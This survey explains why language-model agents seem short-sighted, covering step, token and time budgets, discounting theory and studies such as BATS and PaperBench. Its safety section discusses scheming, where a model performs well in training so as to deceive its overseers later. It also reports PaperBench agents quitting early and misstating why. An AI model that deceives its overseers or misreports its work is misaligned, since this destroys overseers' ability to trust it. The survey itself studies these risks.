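# How losing track of steps, deadlines and budgets can make language-model agents look short-sighted

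## Agents, their limits and what it means to be short-sighted

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line and reading the results. People use agents to repair software, write market research and run experiments, often unsupervised, and usually limit the steps, money or time an agent can use. Agents often misjudge how much of that limit remains. An agent with plenty of time left may hand in its work early and skip checks because it wrongly estimates that its time is nearly up, or because it gives little weight to anything that happens later. The two cases look alike from the outside. This behaviour is usually called myopia, but *apparent myopia* is the safer term while the cause is unclear.

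### How an agent runs

The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, passes it messages, runs its tools and enforces any limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. Software then converts this text into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a piece of text. The model produces more tokens, which software converts back into text. That text contains either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a request, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

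The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, and nothing checks whether the task is complete. A question to the user ends the run just as a finished answer does, so an agent can "stop early" simply by writing a message without a tool call.

*Agent loop*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for developers who use its Claude models, describes a short run in which a user asks for failing tests to be fixed. In the first step, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the two relevant files. In the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in one sentence. (Anthropic calls each step a turn, a word that Bolin uses for everything between the user's message and the agent's reply.) A cap of two steps would have stopped the run before the edit, and a cap of three would have left the code fixed but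 the user without a report, because the final message also counts as a step.

The prompt is the model's working memory. Codex sends the whole history again with every query, so the prompt keeps growing. The prompt and the model's output must together fit within the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window holds a million tokens on the company's newest models and 200,000 on others. When a run approaches that limit, the harness can compact the history by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, which could include a budget the user mentioned only in the first message.

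### The limits on a run, and which of them the model can read

An operator can cap an agent's steps, tool calls, tokens, money or clock time, and can combine these caps. Docker's *Budget* documents a harness that can limit money, tokens and time, and that stops the run when it crosses any of these limits. The time limit counts only the time that the agents spend working.

In *Budgets*, a tutorial from Anthropic, Avilla (2026) demonstrates what can happen when an agent isn't told about an enforced spending cap. Avilla asked for a brief on a software market and told the agent to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete. The platform had a ten-cent cap, which the instructions didn't mention. The session paused after eleven tool calls and about fourteen seconds of activity, before the agent had written any of the brief. It had spent twelve cents, because the platform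 checks spending between queries and the last one can exceed the cap. When Avilla raised the cap to five dollars, the agent resumed and finished for $1.83. Someone who saw only the first fourteen seconds might blame the missing brief on poor planning, but the agent's instructions gave it no reason to start writing sooner.

A model needs the cap and the amount used to work out how much of a budget remains. How much of this information its own text contains varies a good deal between kinds of budget.

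| Budget | Amount used, as far as the transcript shows it | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The model can count past rounds, unless compaction has removed them | The cap |
| Tool calls | The model can count past calls, with the same exception | The cap |
| Tokens | A rough guess from the length of the text | An exact count and the cap |
| Money | Very little, since cost depends on token counts and prices | The running cost and the cap |
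| Clock time | Whatever timestamps and durations happen to appear in messages and logs | A clock reading and the deadline |

Some harnesses and model providers supply the missing numbers, but fewer than one might expect. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are its only models that automatically receive running updates on how much space is left in the context window. An update after a tool call might show 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 left.

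Developers can instead opt in to a countdown on many of the newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives an example in which an agent audits code over three queries with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The harness resends the growing history each time, but the countdown subtracts only the new tokens (5,000, then 6,800, then 7,200), which leaves 81,000. A model that estimated its usage by adding up the size of every prompt would get a larger figure. The countdown is advisory, so the model may run past it. A separate limit does cut off output, but it applies to each query rather than the whole run, and the agent may have no way to read it.

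### Time without a clock

Clock time is a special case because a language model has no internal clock. It can only infer time from its context, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note in *AgentTime* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents judge and control their running time. The model does no computing between queries, so a one-second wait for a tool and an hour-long wait look the same in the prompt unless something records the time.

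One thing a model can go by is length. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, proposed that models treat tokens as units of time, so that

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

Researchers showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses of very different lengths and asked which response had taken longer to generate. The models picked correctly between 67% and 92% of the time from the text alone, and between 93% and 100% of the time when also given token counts. The researchers then kept the token counts but added timestamps that contradicted the lengths. The two smallest models got only 13% and 16% right, apparently because they still judged by length, while the two models trained to reason at length scored 94% and 99%.

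The formula holds only when the rate is steady, which is roughly true of a model's own output but not of text that arrives from outside. Wang and colleagues give the example of one user who thinks for a long time and types a few words, and another who pastes in a long passage within seconds. Tools cause the same problem in an agent's run, since a test suite may take forty minutes and return one line.

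Agents therefore rely heavily on written cues about time. Every transcript that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined contained some, such as timestamps in logs or the durations of tool calls. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol how long its finished runs had taken, its answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with the cues and 5.38 without them. In an agentic test in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), guesses made before starting overshot five- to tenfold. Even an agent with a good sense of time can't know about a deadline that nobody mentions. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko set a hidden cutoff for each task, and 41 of their runs ended by hitting it.

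Many harnesses let the agent look up the time, but agents don't always do so. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents in conversations that a user resumed after a break. Agents built on four reasoning models called a clock tool in 157 of 168 responses when the prompt left out the date, and in 30 of 168 when the prompt included it. An agent built on a fifth model called the clock once in 42 responses when the prompt left out the date. The requests in these tests made it fairly clear that the agent needed the date, but an agent in the middle of a repair job may get no such cue.

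Agents can also lose track of time when they are given timestamps, because the model still has to subtract them to work out how much time has passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied whether agents consider the age of their information when deciding whether to call a tool again. They mostly gave the agents absolute timestamps, and the agents still made mistakes. In a simpler version, they stated the elapsed time directly, so the software around the model kept track of it instead.

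### Preferring sooner to later

Time preference is how much less an agent values a reward because it comes later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, write the value of an option as its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay, and assume that the agent picks the option with the higher value. In the simplest version, each step of delay multiplies the value by the same number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ, so a reward *r* that arrives after *t* steps is worth γ^*t* × *r* now. Researchers more often describe people with a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Which curve fits language models is an open question.

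Suppose an agent can submit its work now for 10 points, or test it first and submit four steps later for 15. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9⁴ × 15, or about 9.8 points, so the agent submits now. With a factor of 0.95, it is worth about 12.2 points, so the agent tests first. But an agent with a factor of 1, which does not discount at all, also submits now if it believes only three steps remain, because it expects to run out of steps before it can earn the 15 points.

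Researchers measure a model's time preference in two ways. The first is to ask the model to choose between a payment now and one later. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for models, offers $100 now or some other sum after a delay of between one month and five years. The point at which a model switches from one to the other implies an interest rate. A model that is indifferent between $100 today and $105 in a year has an annual rate of 5%, or a discount factor of about 0.95. These answers are *stated* preferences, and because the *EconEvals* question has the model choose on behalf of a user, they may be closer to financial advice than to the model's own preference. Answers can also change with the wording of the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that some reasoning models moved to later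 options under future-oriented prompts, and proposes the size of such shifts as a measure in its own right. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that models were more patient than people on a standard questionnaire, but not consistently across contexts.

The second way is to watch what the agent does in a task and infer the preference that would explain it. This *enacted* preference can differ from the stated one. An agent that chooses the larger, later sum in a questionnaire may still submit for 10 points when testing would have brought 15. However, the questionnaire states both delays, whereas in the task the agent has to keep track of the remaining steps. To calculate a discount factor, an observer therefore has to assume how many steps the agent believed it had left. If it believed it had at least four and understood what testing would bring, submitting early implies a factor below about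 0.904, but if it believed it had three, submitting early implies nothing about its patience.

### Why the cause matters for safety

One of the main worries about advanced AI is that a model might behave well for strategic reasons. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training to gain power later, which others call deceptive alignment. In his account, a schemer must care about results beyond the episode, which is roughly the period over which training directly pressures the model to get results. Training on short episodes does not rule this out, because a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could still end up wanting as many coins as possible over all time. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a forum post about models that seek reward for its own sake, argues that models wanting reward only in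 the current episode are less dangerous. They lose nothing if their developers withdraw them, so they have no reason to hide bad behaviour to stay in use. Among near-future reward-seekers, the post tentatively assigns a probability of 55% to this type and 45% to models that look further ahead.

Real short-sightedness would be reassuring because it would make a long deception hardly worthwhile to the agent. If an agent discounted by 0.9 per step, and the same factor applied to whatever follows the run, it would value a payoff 200 steps away at less than a billionth of its face value. An agent that cuts corners because it has lost count offers no such reassurance. A clock or a step counter would stop the corner-cutting without changing whatever the agent cares about beyond the task, so the behaviour was weak evidence about its goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*,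 another forum post, makes the stronger general claim that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. Even impatience that persists with a visible counter should be interpreted cautiously, since a model might discount the steps within a task and still care about what happens after it.

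## How a wrong belief about the time left produces short-sighted choices

Suppose an agent has a partial fix for a bug and six steps left. It can submit the fix now, which earns 10 points and ends the run, or spend four more steps rebuilding the faulty component and earn 16 points. The rebuild leaves the program broken until the fourth step, so an agent that runs out of steps partway gets nothing and can't go back to the 10 points. An agent that knows six steps remain and does not discount later rewards chooses the rebuild, since it has enough steps to finish and 16 is more than 10.

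### Three reasons to bank the points

One reason to bank is impatience. With a discount factor of γ, the 16 points are worth 16γ⁴ now, which is less than 10 when γ is below about 0.889 (the fourth root of 10/16).

A perfectly patient agent also banks if it has lost count and believes that fewer than four steps remain. Or it may have no particular number in mind, but believe that the harness has the same chance *h* of ending the run at each step. By its estimate, the chance of completing four steps is then (1 − *h*)⁴, so the rebuild is worth (1 − *h*)⁴ × 16 points on average. This is less than 10 if *h* is more than about 11%.

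A patient agent's choice depends on the probability it assigns to having at least four steps left. The rebuild is worth 16 times that probability, so the agent banks when the probability is below 62.5%. An agent that believes there is a 12% chance of a cut-off at each step gives itself a 60% chance of completing four steps, so it banks. Yet it expects to complete about 7.3 more steps on average, which is more than the six that really remain. Someone who asked it for a single best guess might therefore conclude that it believed it had plenty of time.

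Impatience and a belief that work may be cut off can together produce a short-sighted choice that neither would produce alone. An agent that has a discount factor of 0.94 and expects no cut-off values the rebuild at about 12.5 points and keeps working. So does a patient agent that believes there is a 6% chance of a cut-off per step. An agent with both that discount factor and that belief values the rebuild at 0.94⁸ × 16, or about 9.8 points, and banks. An observer who attributed this choice entirely to impatience would infer a discount factor below 0.889, when the real one is 0.94.

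### Why a constant risk of cut-off acts like a discount factor

The formulas for impatience and for a feared cut-off have the same shape. If the run has a constant chance *h* of ending at each step, the agent has a (1 − *h*)^*t* chance of still being at work after *t* steps, and a reward *r* at that point is worth

(1 − *h*)^*t* × *r*

on average. A patient agent that fears a 15% chance of cut-off at each step therefore values every future reward just as an impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.85 does.

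Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that this holds for whole courses of action as well as for single rewards. For any policy (a rule for choosing actions), the expected total reward with a discount factor γ and no risk of the run ending equals the expected total with no discounting and a 1 − γ chance of the run ending at each step. An agent that discounts and an agent that expects this risk therefore agree on the value of every policy, and so on which is best. As long as their beliefs stay fixed, no record of their choices, however long, could tell them apart, so experiments that aim to do so have to change what the agent knows about the limit.

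The result depends on three assumptions: the chance of a cut-off is the same at every step, whatever the agent does; a cut-off takes away the agent's future rewards but adds no other penalty; and the agent maximizes only its average total reward. A real step cap violates the first assumption, because the chance that it ends the run is zero at every step before the last and 100% at the last. Early in the run, an agent that treats a fixed cap as a constant risk therefore overestimates the chance of being cut off soon, and near the end it underestimates that chance.

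### When the agent doesn't know how large the risk is

An agent may be unsure whether cut-offs are common or rare. The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out the consequences in 1998, and Fedus and colleagues restate his derivation. It uses a hazard rate λ, which is close to the chance of a cut-off per step when that chance is small. If the agent knows λ, the chance that the run lasts *t* steps is e^(−λ*t*), which is ordinary exponential discounting. If it doesn't know λ, it has to average this over all the values it thinks possible. Sozou showed that when those values follow an exponential distribution with mean *k*, so that low rates are more likely than high ones, the average is

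1 / (1 + *kt*).

This is a hyperbolic curve, and it flattens because high-risk runs mostly end early. A run that reaches its fiftieth step was probably a safe one, so the fifty-first step adds little danger.

In the example, an agent with these beliefs banks if 16 / (1 + 4*k*) is less than 10, which requires *k* to be above 0.15. If *k* is 0.2, the agent values the rebuild at about 8.9 points, so it banks. If both rewards are then moved ten steps further away, the agent chooses between 10 points after ten steps and 16 points after fourteen. It values these at about 3.3 and 4.2 points, so it prefers to wait. An exponential discounter would never reverse its choice like this, so an observer might suspect a lack of self-control, although the agent is fully patient and only uncertain about the risk.

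Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's reasoning compares two choices made at the same moment. It does not explain why someone would choose the larger reward and then switch to the smaller one as time passes. Sozou's reasoning predicts the reverse, because each safe step is evidence that the risk is low. After five safe steps, the agent in the example would lower *k* from 0.2 to 0.1, value the rebuild at 11.4 points and keep working. If agents bank early for this reason, they should do so less often as a run continues.

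Under a fixed cap, an agent's estimate of the time left gets worse if it treats each step that passes without a cutoff as evidence that the run will continue. With a cap of 30 steps, such an agent is most confident of continuing at step 29, when only one step remains.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain switching by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird chooses between raspberries that will probably ripen soon and more nourishing blackberries that will probably ripen later. Either fruit might ripen early. That chance adds more to the value of the blackberries, because they are the larger reward, but it shrinks each day that nothing ripens. They prove that if the bird is ever indifferent between the two, it prefers the blackberries before that moment and the raspberries after it. They first assume that the chance of early ripening is spread evenly over time and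 is the same for both fruits, then extend the result to a wider class of cases. An agent that abandons a long task halfway might be reasoning similarly, having hoped for an early breakthrough that did not come.

### The opposite error, and two meanings of "myopic"

So far the agent has thought it had too little time. Now suppose that only three steps remain but the agent believes there are six. It starts the rebuild, the harness stops it after the third step, and it gets nothing. For a patient agent, the four combinations of belief and fact are these:

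| | Agent believes six steps remain | Agent believes three steps remain |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps really remain | Rebuilds, earns 16 | Banks 10 |
| Three steps really remain | Rebuilds, earns 0 | Banks 10 |

The agent loses 6 points if it underestimates the steps it has left and 10 if it overestimates them. It should therefore keep working only if the chance that it has enough steps is at least 62.5%, and bank otherwise. This means some early submissions are sensible caution.

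People call agents myopic both for underestimating the time left and for overestimating it, although the resulting behaviours are nearly opposite. An agent that underestimates the time left takes a smaller reward early when it could have waited for a larger one. An agent that overestimates it, or does not know that a limit exists, reaches the limit before it has saved a working version, written the summary or done the final check. Avilla's market-research agent failed in this second way when it hit an unannounced spending cap before writing any of its brief.

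Impatience explains the early submission but not the failed rebuild. An agent that knows it has three steps left will bank its 10 points at any discount factor above zero, because otherwise it gets nothing. Impatience can make an agent fail to prepare for the end only if preparing means giving up something now. An agent might skip its handover notes, for example, because writing them takes a step it could use for work with an immediate reward. So if an agent runs out of steps with nothing to show, and saving its work would not have meant giving up anything, a wrong belief about the time left is a more natural explanation than impatience.

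### Agents that learn without seeing the time left

Training can also build a wrong belief about time into an agent's habits. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues studied this in programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. If every run stops after *T* steps, the number of steps left is part of the agent's situation, just as its position is. An agent that can't observe that number can't distinguish two moments that differ only in the time left, even when they call for different actions.

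The end of the run then seems random to the agent, with a probability that depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent stands still for the whole run, the run ends on 1 in *T* of the steps it spends at its starting position, but if it always leaves that position at once, it never sees a run end there. With runs of nine steps, the agent that stands still sees an 11.1% risk of the run ending at each step. If it took that risk to be constant, the risk would be just high enough to make it bank in the earlier example.

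Pardo and colleagues support their argument with a formal description of the problem, several small tasks and a set of experiments, but do not offer a general theorem about short-sightedness. In one task, an agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. The agent loses a point for each move but none for standing still, and the run ends after three steps. An agent that could see the time left went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent that couldn't see the time left always set off for the nearest goal, even when it had no chance of arriving, so it lost points on moves that earned nothing.

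The agent erred because it estimated the value of each square partly from the value of the next one. It learned to value the squares beside the goals at 49 and 19 points, and some of that value spread to squares from which no run could reach a goal in time. Learning methods that use the total reward of complete runs avoid this error, though Pardo and colleagues note that these methods still fail on other tasks if the agent can't see the time left.

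They then reused the grid, but kept the three-step limit only as a convenience for training. The agent was meant to learn how to act with unlimited time, so the best policy was to walk to the 50-point goal from anywhere. The original agent still went to the nearest goal, which had been overambitious under a real limit but was short-sighted without one. When the researchers stopped treating a timeout as the end of all reward during training, the agent learned to go to the 50-point goal. The result shows that training on short runs can teach an agent to choose a smaller, nearer reward, even if nobody intends it to value later rewards less.

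In another task, the failure looks like timidity. The agent can wait and earn nothing, or jump and earn one point, but after jumping it loses a point on every remaining step. It should wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't see the time left does best by never jumping.

In simulated robot control, adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved results on several of 19 tasks. The benefit was greatest when the agent did not discount future rewards. In one task, a one-legged robot earned reward for moving forward, and the agent that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This would be a bad way to move if the run continued, but it was correct given the time limit. So an agent may disregard what happens after the end because it has tracked the time well.

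These results apply only partly to language-model agents. Pardo and colleagues trained small networks that mostly acted on the current situation alone, whereas a language-model agent can usually count past steps in its transcript. They point out that if the limit never varies, knowing how much time has passed is enough to know how much is left. But an agent faces the difficulty they describe when limits differ between runs and nobody states them, or when compaction has removed the early steps from the transcript.

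### Patient agents that can't see far ahead

An agent can know exactly how many steps remain and still be unsure how good its result will be. Gabaix and Laibson (2022) prove in *Myopia and Discounting* that this uncertainty alone can make a perfectly patient agent behave as if it discounted the future.

In their model, the agent estimates a future reward by imagining it, which gives the true value plus random error. The error is right on average but becomes more variable the further away the reward is. Because the agent knows that its estimates are unreliable, it combines them with what it expects from rewards of that kind in general. If that general expectation is zero, its final estimate is on average the true value multiplied by

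*D*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + error variance at *t* / variance of true values).

This shrinks as *t* grows, like a discount function. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, the function becomes 1 / (1 + α*t*), where α is the error variance for a single step divided by the variance of true values. This is the same hyperbolic curve that Sozou derived from uncertain risk. In the 10-versus-16 example, the threshold is again 0.15, and above it the agent banks more than half the time. Its choices differ from one occasion to the next because its estimates vary.

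Estimation errors would produce the exponential discount curve that most reinforcement learning uses only if their variance grew exponentially with delay, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible. The assumption that the agent expects zero reward by default also matters. If the agent knows that rebuilds of this sort are usually worth 12 points, its estimate of the 16-point rebuild shrinks towards 12 instead of zero. The estimate stays above 10 on average however noisy it is, so the agent usually keeps working. If a reward is worse than usual for its kind, noise can even make it look better the further away it is.

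Noisy foresight can also make an agent fail to prepare for the end. Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who sees a distant pothole. The driver loses 2 points by swerving and 4 by hitting the pothole, but most potholes are small and this one is hard to see. With the numbers they choose, the driver estimates the damage at 1.3 points on average, so the driver stays on course and hits it. An agent that sees a vague warning in a log and carries on may be in much the same position.

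They then imagine a "confused social scientist" who assumes that such an agent discounts and fits a standard statistical model to its choices. They prove that this scientist recovers a precise discount function, equal to *D*(*t*) apart from a scaling factor, even though the agent does not discount at all. The proof assumes ideal conditions for the scientist, including complete knowledge of the rest of the decision problem. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the agent discounts, which is a problem for any attempt to estimate an agent's patience from its choices.

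Better foresight should make an agent more patient if its impatience comes from noisy foresight, but not if it really prefers sooner rewards. Gabaix and Laibson cite experiments by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting when the same trade-off was presented as a search for food. This suggests that a language-model agent's apparent patience might differ between familiar and unfamiliar tasks even when it counts the remaining steps correctly.

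### Forgetting that looks like procrastination

An agent may know about a limit at the start and later lose track of it. Economists have studied a similar problem in people, who mean to do something before a deadline and never do it. In *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, Ericson (2014) models a person who can complete a task once, with effort today and a benefit tomorrow. Each day the person still remembers the task with probability ρ, and once they forget it, they never remember it again. The person may also have a present bias, multiplying the value of everything after today by an extra factor β below 1.

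Suppose a task costs 0.5 and brings a benefit of 1, with β at 0.8 and no other discounting. Acting today is worth 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. Planning to act tomorrow seems to be worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.4, so a person who trusts their memory puts the task off. If they don't foresee that they will feel the same way tomorrow, they put it off every day until the deadline. On that day, not acting would bring them nothing, so they act if they still remember. With a 90% chance of remembering from each day to the next and a deadline 15 days away, only about 21% of such people still remember and act.

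Most people have missed a worthwhile deadline, and someone who remembered it would do that only if β were below 0.5. An observer who assumes that nobody forgets would therefore conclude that present bias is far stronger than the model's β of 0.8 implies. In the version that Ericson published in 2017, a calibration exercise confirms that assuming perfect memory distorts estimates of present bias, because imperfect memory makes people much less likely to complete the task at the deadline.

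Ericson proves that forgetting makes no difference to a person without present bias when the task is equally hard every day, because that person acts at once. If the difficulty varies, even a patient person has good reason to wait for an easy day and may forget while waiting, which can look just like procrastination. In *Forgetting and Heterogeneity in Task Delay*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider analysed 6.6 million New York parking tickets and found that forgetting played a major role in late payment. The city's letters seemed to work mostly as reminders, and their content mattered little.

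The closest parallel in a language-model agent is compaction, which can suddenly remove an instruction such as "stop after 40 steps and leave two for the report." As in Ericson's model, the loss is permanent unless something outside the agent repeats the instruction. If the agent has left the report until last, perhaps for good reason, it will run out of steps before writing it, however much it valued the report at the start.

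## Step and tool-call limits that agents leave unused or ignore

In experiments with step and tool-call limits, agents often stop long before they reach the limit. An agent that stops early may have lost count, may tend to finish as soon as it has a plausible answer, or may have judged that more calls would not help. The number of unused calls doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

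### Search agents that used a seventh of their searches

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. Their main test was BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions that take persistent searching. They also used BrowseComp-ZH, which has 289 questions in Chinese, and HLE-Search, which has 200 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam that require a search. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

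The standard agent followed ReAct, a common version of the agent loop. It had two tools, one that searched the web and returned short snippets and one that fetched the full text of a page. Each tool had its own cap on calls, and the run ended when the agent gave an answer or reached either cap. The agent received no information about how many calls it had left.

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 calls per tool barely changed how much an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro searched. On BrowseComp, it went from 13.8 to 14.2 searches per question, and its accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%. With the higher cap, it left about 86 searches and 99 page visits unused on average, and it never reached the cap on either tool. The small gain in accuracy may come from the 9% of questions on which it had hit the cap of 30. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash searched about twice as much, but it reached the cap of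 100 on only 2.6% of questions.

Liu and colleagues explain that the agent stops because it believes it has a good enough answer or is stuck, unaware that it has calls to spare. An agent that never learns its cap has no count of remaining calls to lose, so this differs from losing count in the usual sense. A further test supports the idea that the agent stops out of habit or judgement. Each time the agent proposed an answer, the harness sent a message that it still had budget and should search more, and the run ended only when the agent had declined to call a tool five times in a row. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. By the time the run ended, the agent had read several times that it had calls left, so a belief that it had run out can't explain why it stopped.

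### Showing the agent what is left

The simplest remedy in the study, the Budget Tracker, is text that the harness adds to the prompt. At the start of a run, this text explains that each tool has a budget and gives a guideline for spending it:

- With at least 70% left, send three to five varied queries at once and open up to two or three pages.
- Between 30% and 70%, send two or three precise queries and open one or two pages.
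- Between 10% and 30%, send one narrow query and open one page at most.
- Below 10%, avoid the tool that is running out, and make one more cheap call only if it is essential.

After every tool result, the harness adds a line with the number of calls used and remaining for each tool, so the agent never has to count.

With a cap of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for every model on all three sets of questions. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but all nine are in the same direction. With the tracker and a cap of 10, the agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12.8% of BrowseComp questions right at 6.8 cents each, about as many as the standard agent got with a cap of 100 at 9.9 cents. The standard agent with a cap of 10 was cheaper, at 5.2 cents, but got only 10.3% right.

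The effect was much larger in programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software. With a cap of 50 calls, an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% of the tasks without the tracker and 55.4% with it, and used about 46 calls per task either way. With an average that close to the cap, many runs must have come near it or hit it. The standard agent was probably still working when the harness cut it off, and the tracker probably helped it finish in time. If so, the agent's problem was running out of calls before it finished, rather than stopping early.

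Neither result shows that agents miscount. The tracker gave the agent its cap, a running count and advice on using its budget, while the standard agent had none of these. No agent in the comparison knew its cap but had to keep its own count. If such an agent did as well as one with the tracker, then the standard agent needed the cap, not the running count.

### Making the agent keep going

The fuller method, BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), adds planning and verification to the tracker. To plan, the agent separates broad clues in the question, which can turn up candidate answers, from narrow ones, which are better for checking them. It keeps a checklist of everything it has tried and how many calls each item used. When it proposes an answer, the model checks that answer against each clue, then accepts it, continues on the same path or switches to another, depending partly on how many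 calls remain. After the model accepts an answer, the harness starts a new attempt with the remaining calls. The run ends only when one of the tools runs out of calls, and a model then picks the best of the accepted answers.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a cap of 100 calls per tool.

| Model | Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard | 12.6 | 31.5 | 20.5 |
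| | Budget Tracker | 14.6 | 32.9 | 21.8 |
| | BATS | 24.6 | 46.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Standard | 9.7 | 26.5 | 14.7 |
| | Budget Tracker | 10.7 | 28.7 | 17.3 |
| | BATS | 14.3 | 34.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Standard | 12.2 | 29.1 | 20.5 |
| | Budget Tracker | 14.0 | 31.1 | 23.0 |
| | BATS | 19.1 | 41.5 | 29.0 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, BATS gained 12 points over the standard agent. The tracker accounts for 2.0 of these, and planning and verification together for 4.1. The other 5.9 came from starting again after the model had already accepted an answer. So the standard agent stopped before finding some of the correct answers it could have reached. But BATS made 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost about $1.10 instead of 10 cents, or roughly $8 for each additional correct answer. Whether the standard agent stopped too early depends on how much a correct answer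 is worth, and the agent was not given that value.

Extra calls explain only part of BATS's advantage. Liu and colleagues also ran the standard agent repeatedly until it had used the same budget, then took the most common answer. On 200 BrowseComp questions, this scored lower than BATS at every budget they tried. On BrowseComp-ZH, a version of BATS that stopped at its first accepted answer got over 37% right for about 23 cents a question, while repeated runs of the standard agent cost more than 50 cents a question for a similar result.

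In *PaperBench*, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the runs are still a useful example of agents stopping too soon. The instructions stated the time limit and told the agents to use all of it unless they had reproduced every core result. The researchers also renamed the "submit" tool "end task" to discourage agents from calling it too soon. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still frequently ended their runs early, and the researchers judged that none of the agents planned well for the limited time.

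The agents' explanations had little to do with the time limit. Most often, they claimed that their instructions asked for only a partial reproduction. Some said they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Those who cited the instructions had misread them, perhaps understandably, since the instructions also promised partial credit and warned that there might not be time for everything. A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its behavior, but these suggest a habit of finishing quickly more than a wrong belief about the time left.

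Starace and colleagues then removed the tool for ending the run and told the agent at every query to take only the next step. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 2.6% to 8.5% and its o1 from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had rarely stopped early, fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. The tool and the prompts changed together, so the extra time may not explain all of the gains. With 36 hours instead of 12, o1 reached only 26.0%, and it earned most of its score in the first hour on the papers where the researchers tracked its progress. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) later capped similar agents at one hour for this reason.

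People made better use of the time. On three of the papers, the best attempts by machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. Much work remained after the first hour, but o1 was bad at it, so an agent that stopped then would have lost little, even if it didn't know how much time was left.

### When stopping early makes sense

Extra work often improves an agent's results only slightly. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, compared a single run of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a vote among three runs, which used three times as many tokens. The vote raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.3% on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, and from 38.3% to 44.4% on HotPotQA, where questions require facts from several articles. An agent that did not repeat its searches would have lost almost no accuracy on FEVER and a moderate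 amount on HotPotQA.

Long runs can also be a sign of trouble. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 up to 24 steps to answer multiple-choice questions using a water-chemistry simulator. Runs of 5 to 11 steps ended in the right answer about half the time, runs of 12 to 19 steps about a third of the time, and runs of 20 or more once in eleven. All six runs that reached the limit ended in wrong answers. The long runs consisted largely of failed simulations and repeated calls. Hard questions probably produce both long runs and wrong answers, so these figures don't prove that stopping sooner would have helped, but they give no reason to think that using every step helps either.

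Newer agents still leave most of their steps unused on some tasks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) gave agents up to 12 steps to classify each possible security problem in research artifacts. GPT-5.6 used 2.35 steps on average and Claude Sonnet 5 used 2.49. Claude Sonnet 5 made no tool calls for 36% of the problems and three or more for 49%, which is consistent with deciding case by case whether it had enough evidence. GLM-5.2 took exactly one step for 99% of the problems, which looks more like a habit. A wrong belief about the limit is an unlikely explanation for either pattern, since an agent that has taken only one step has little to count.

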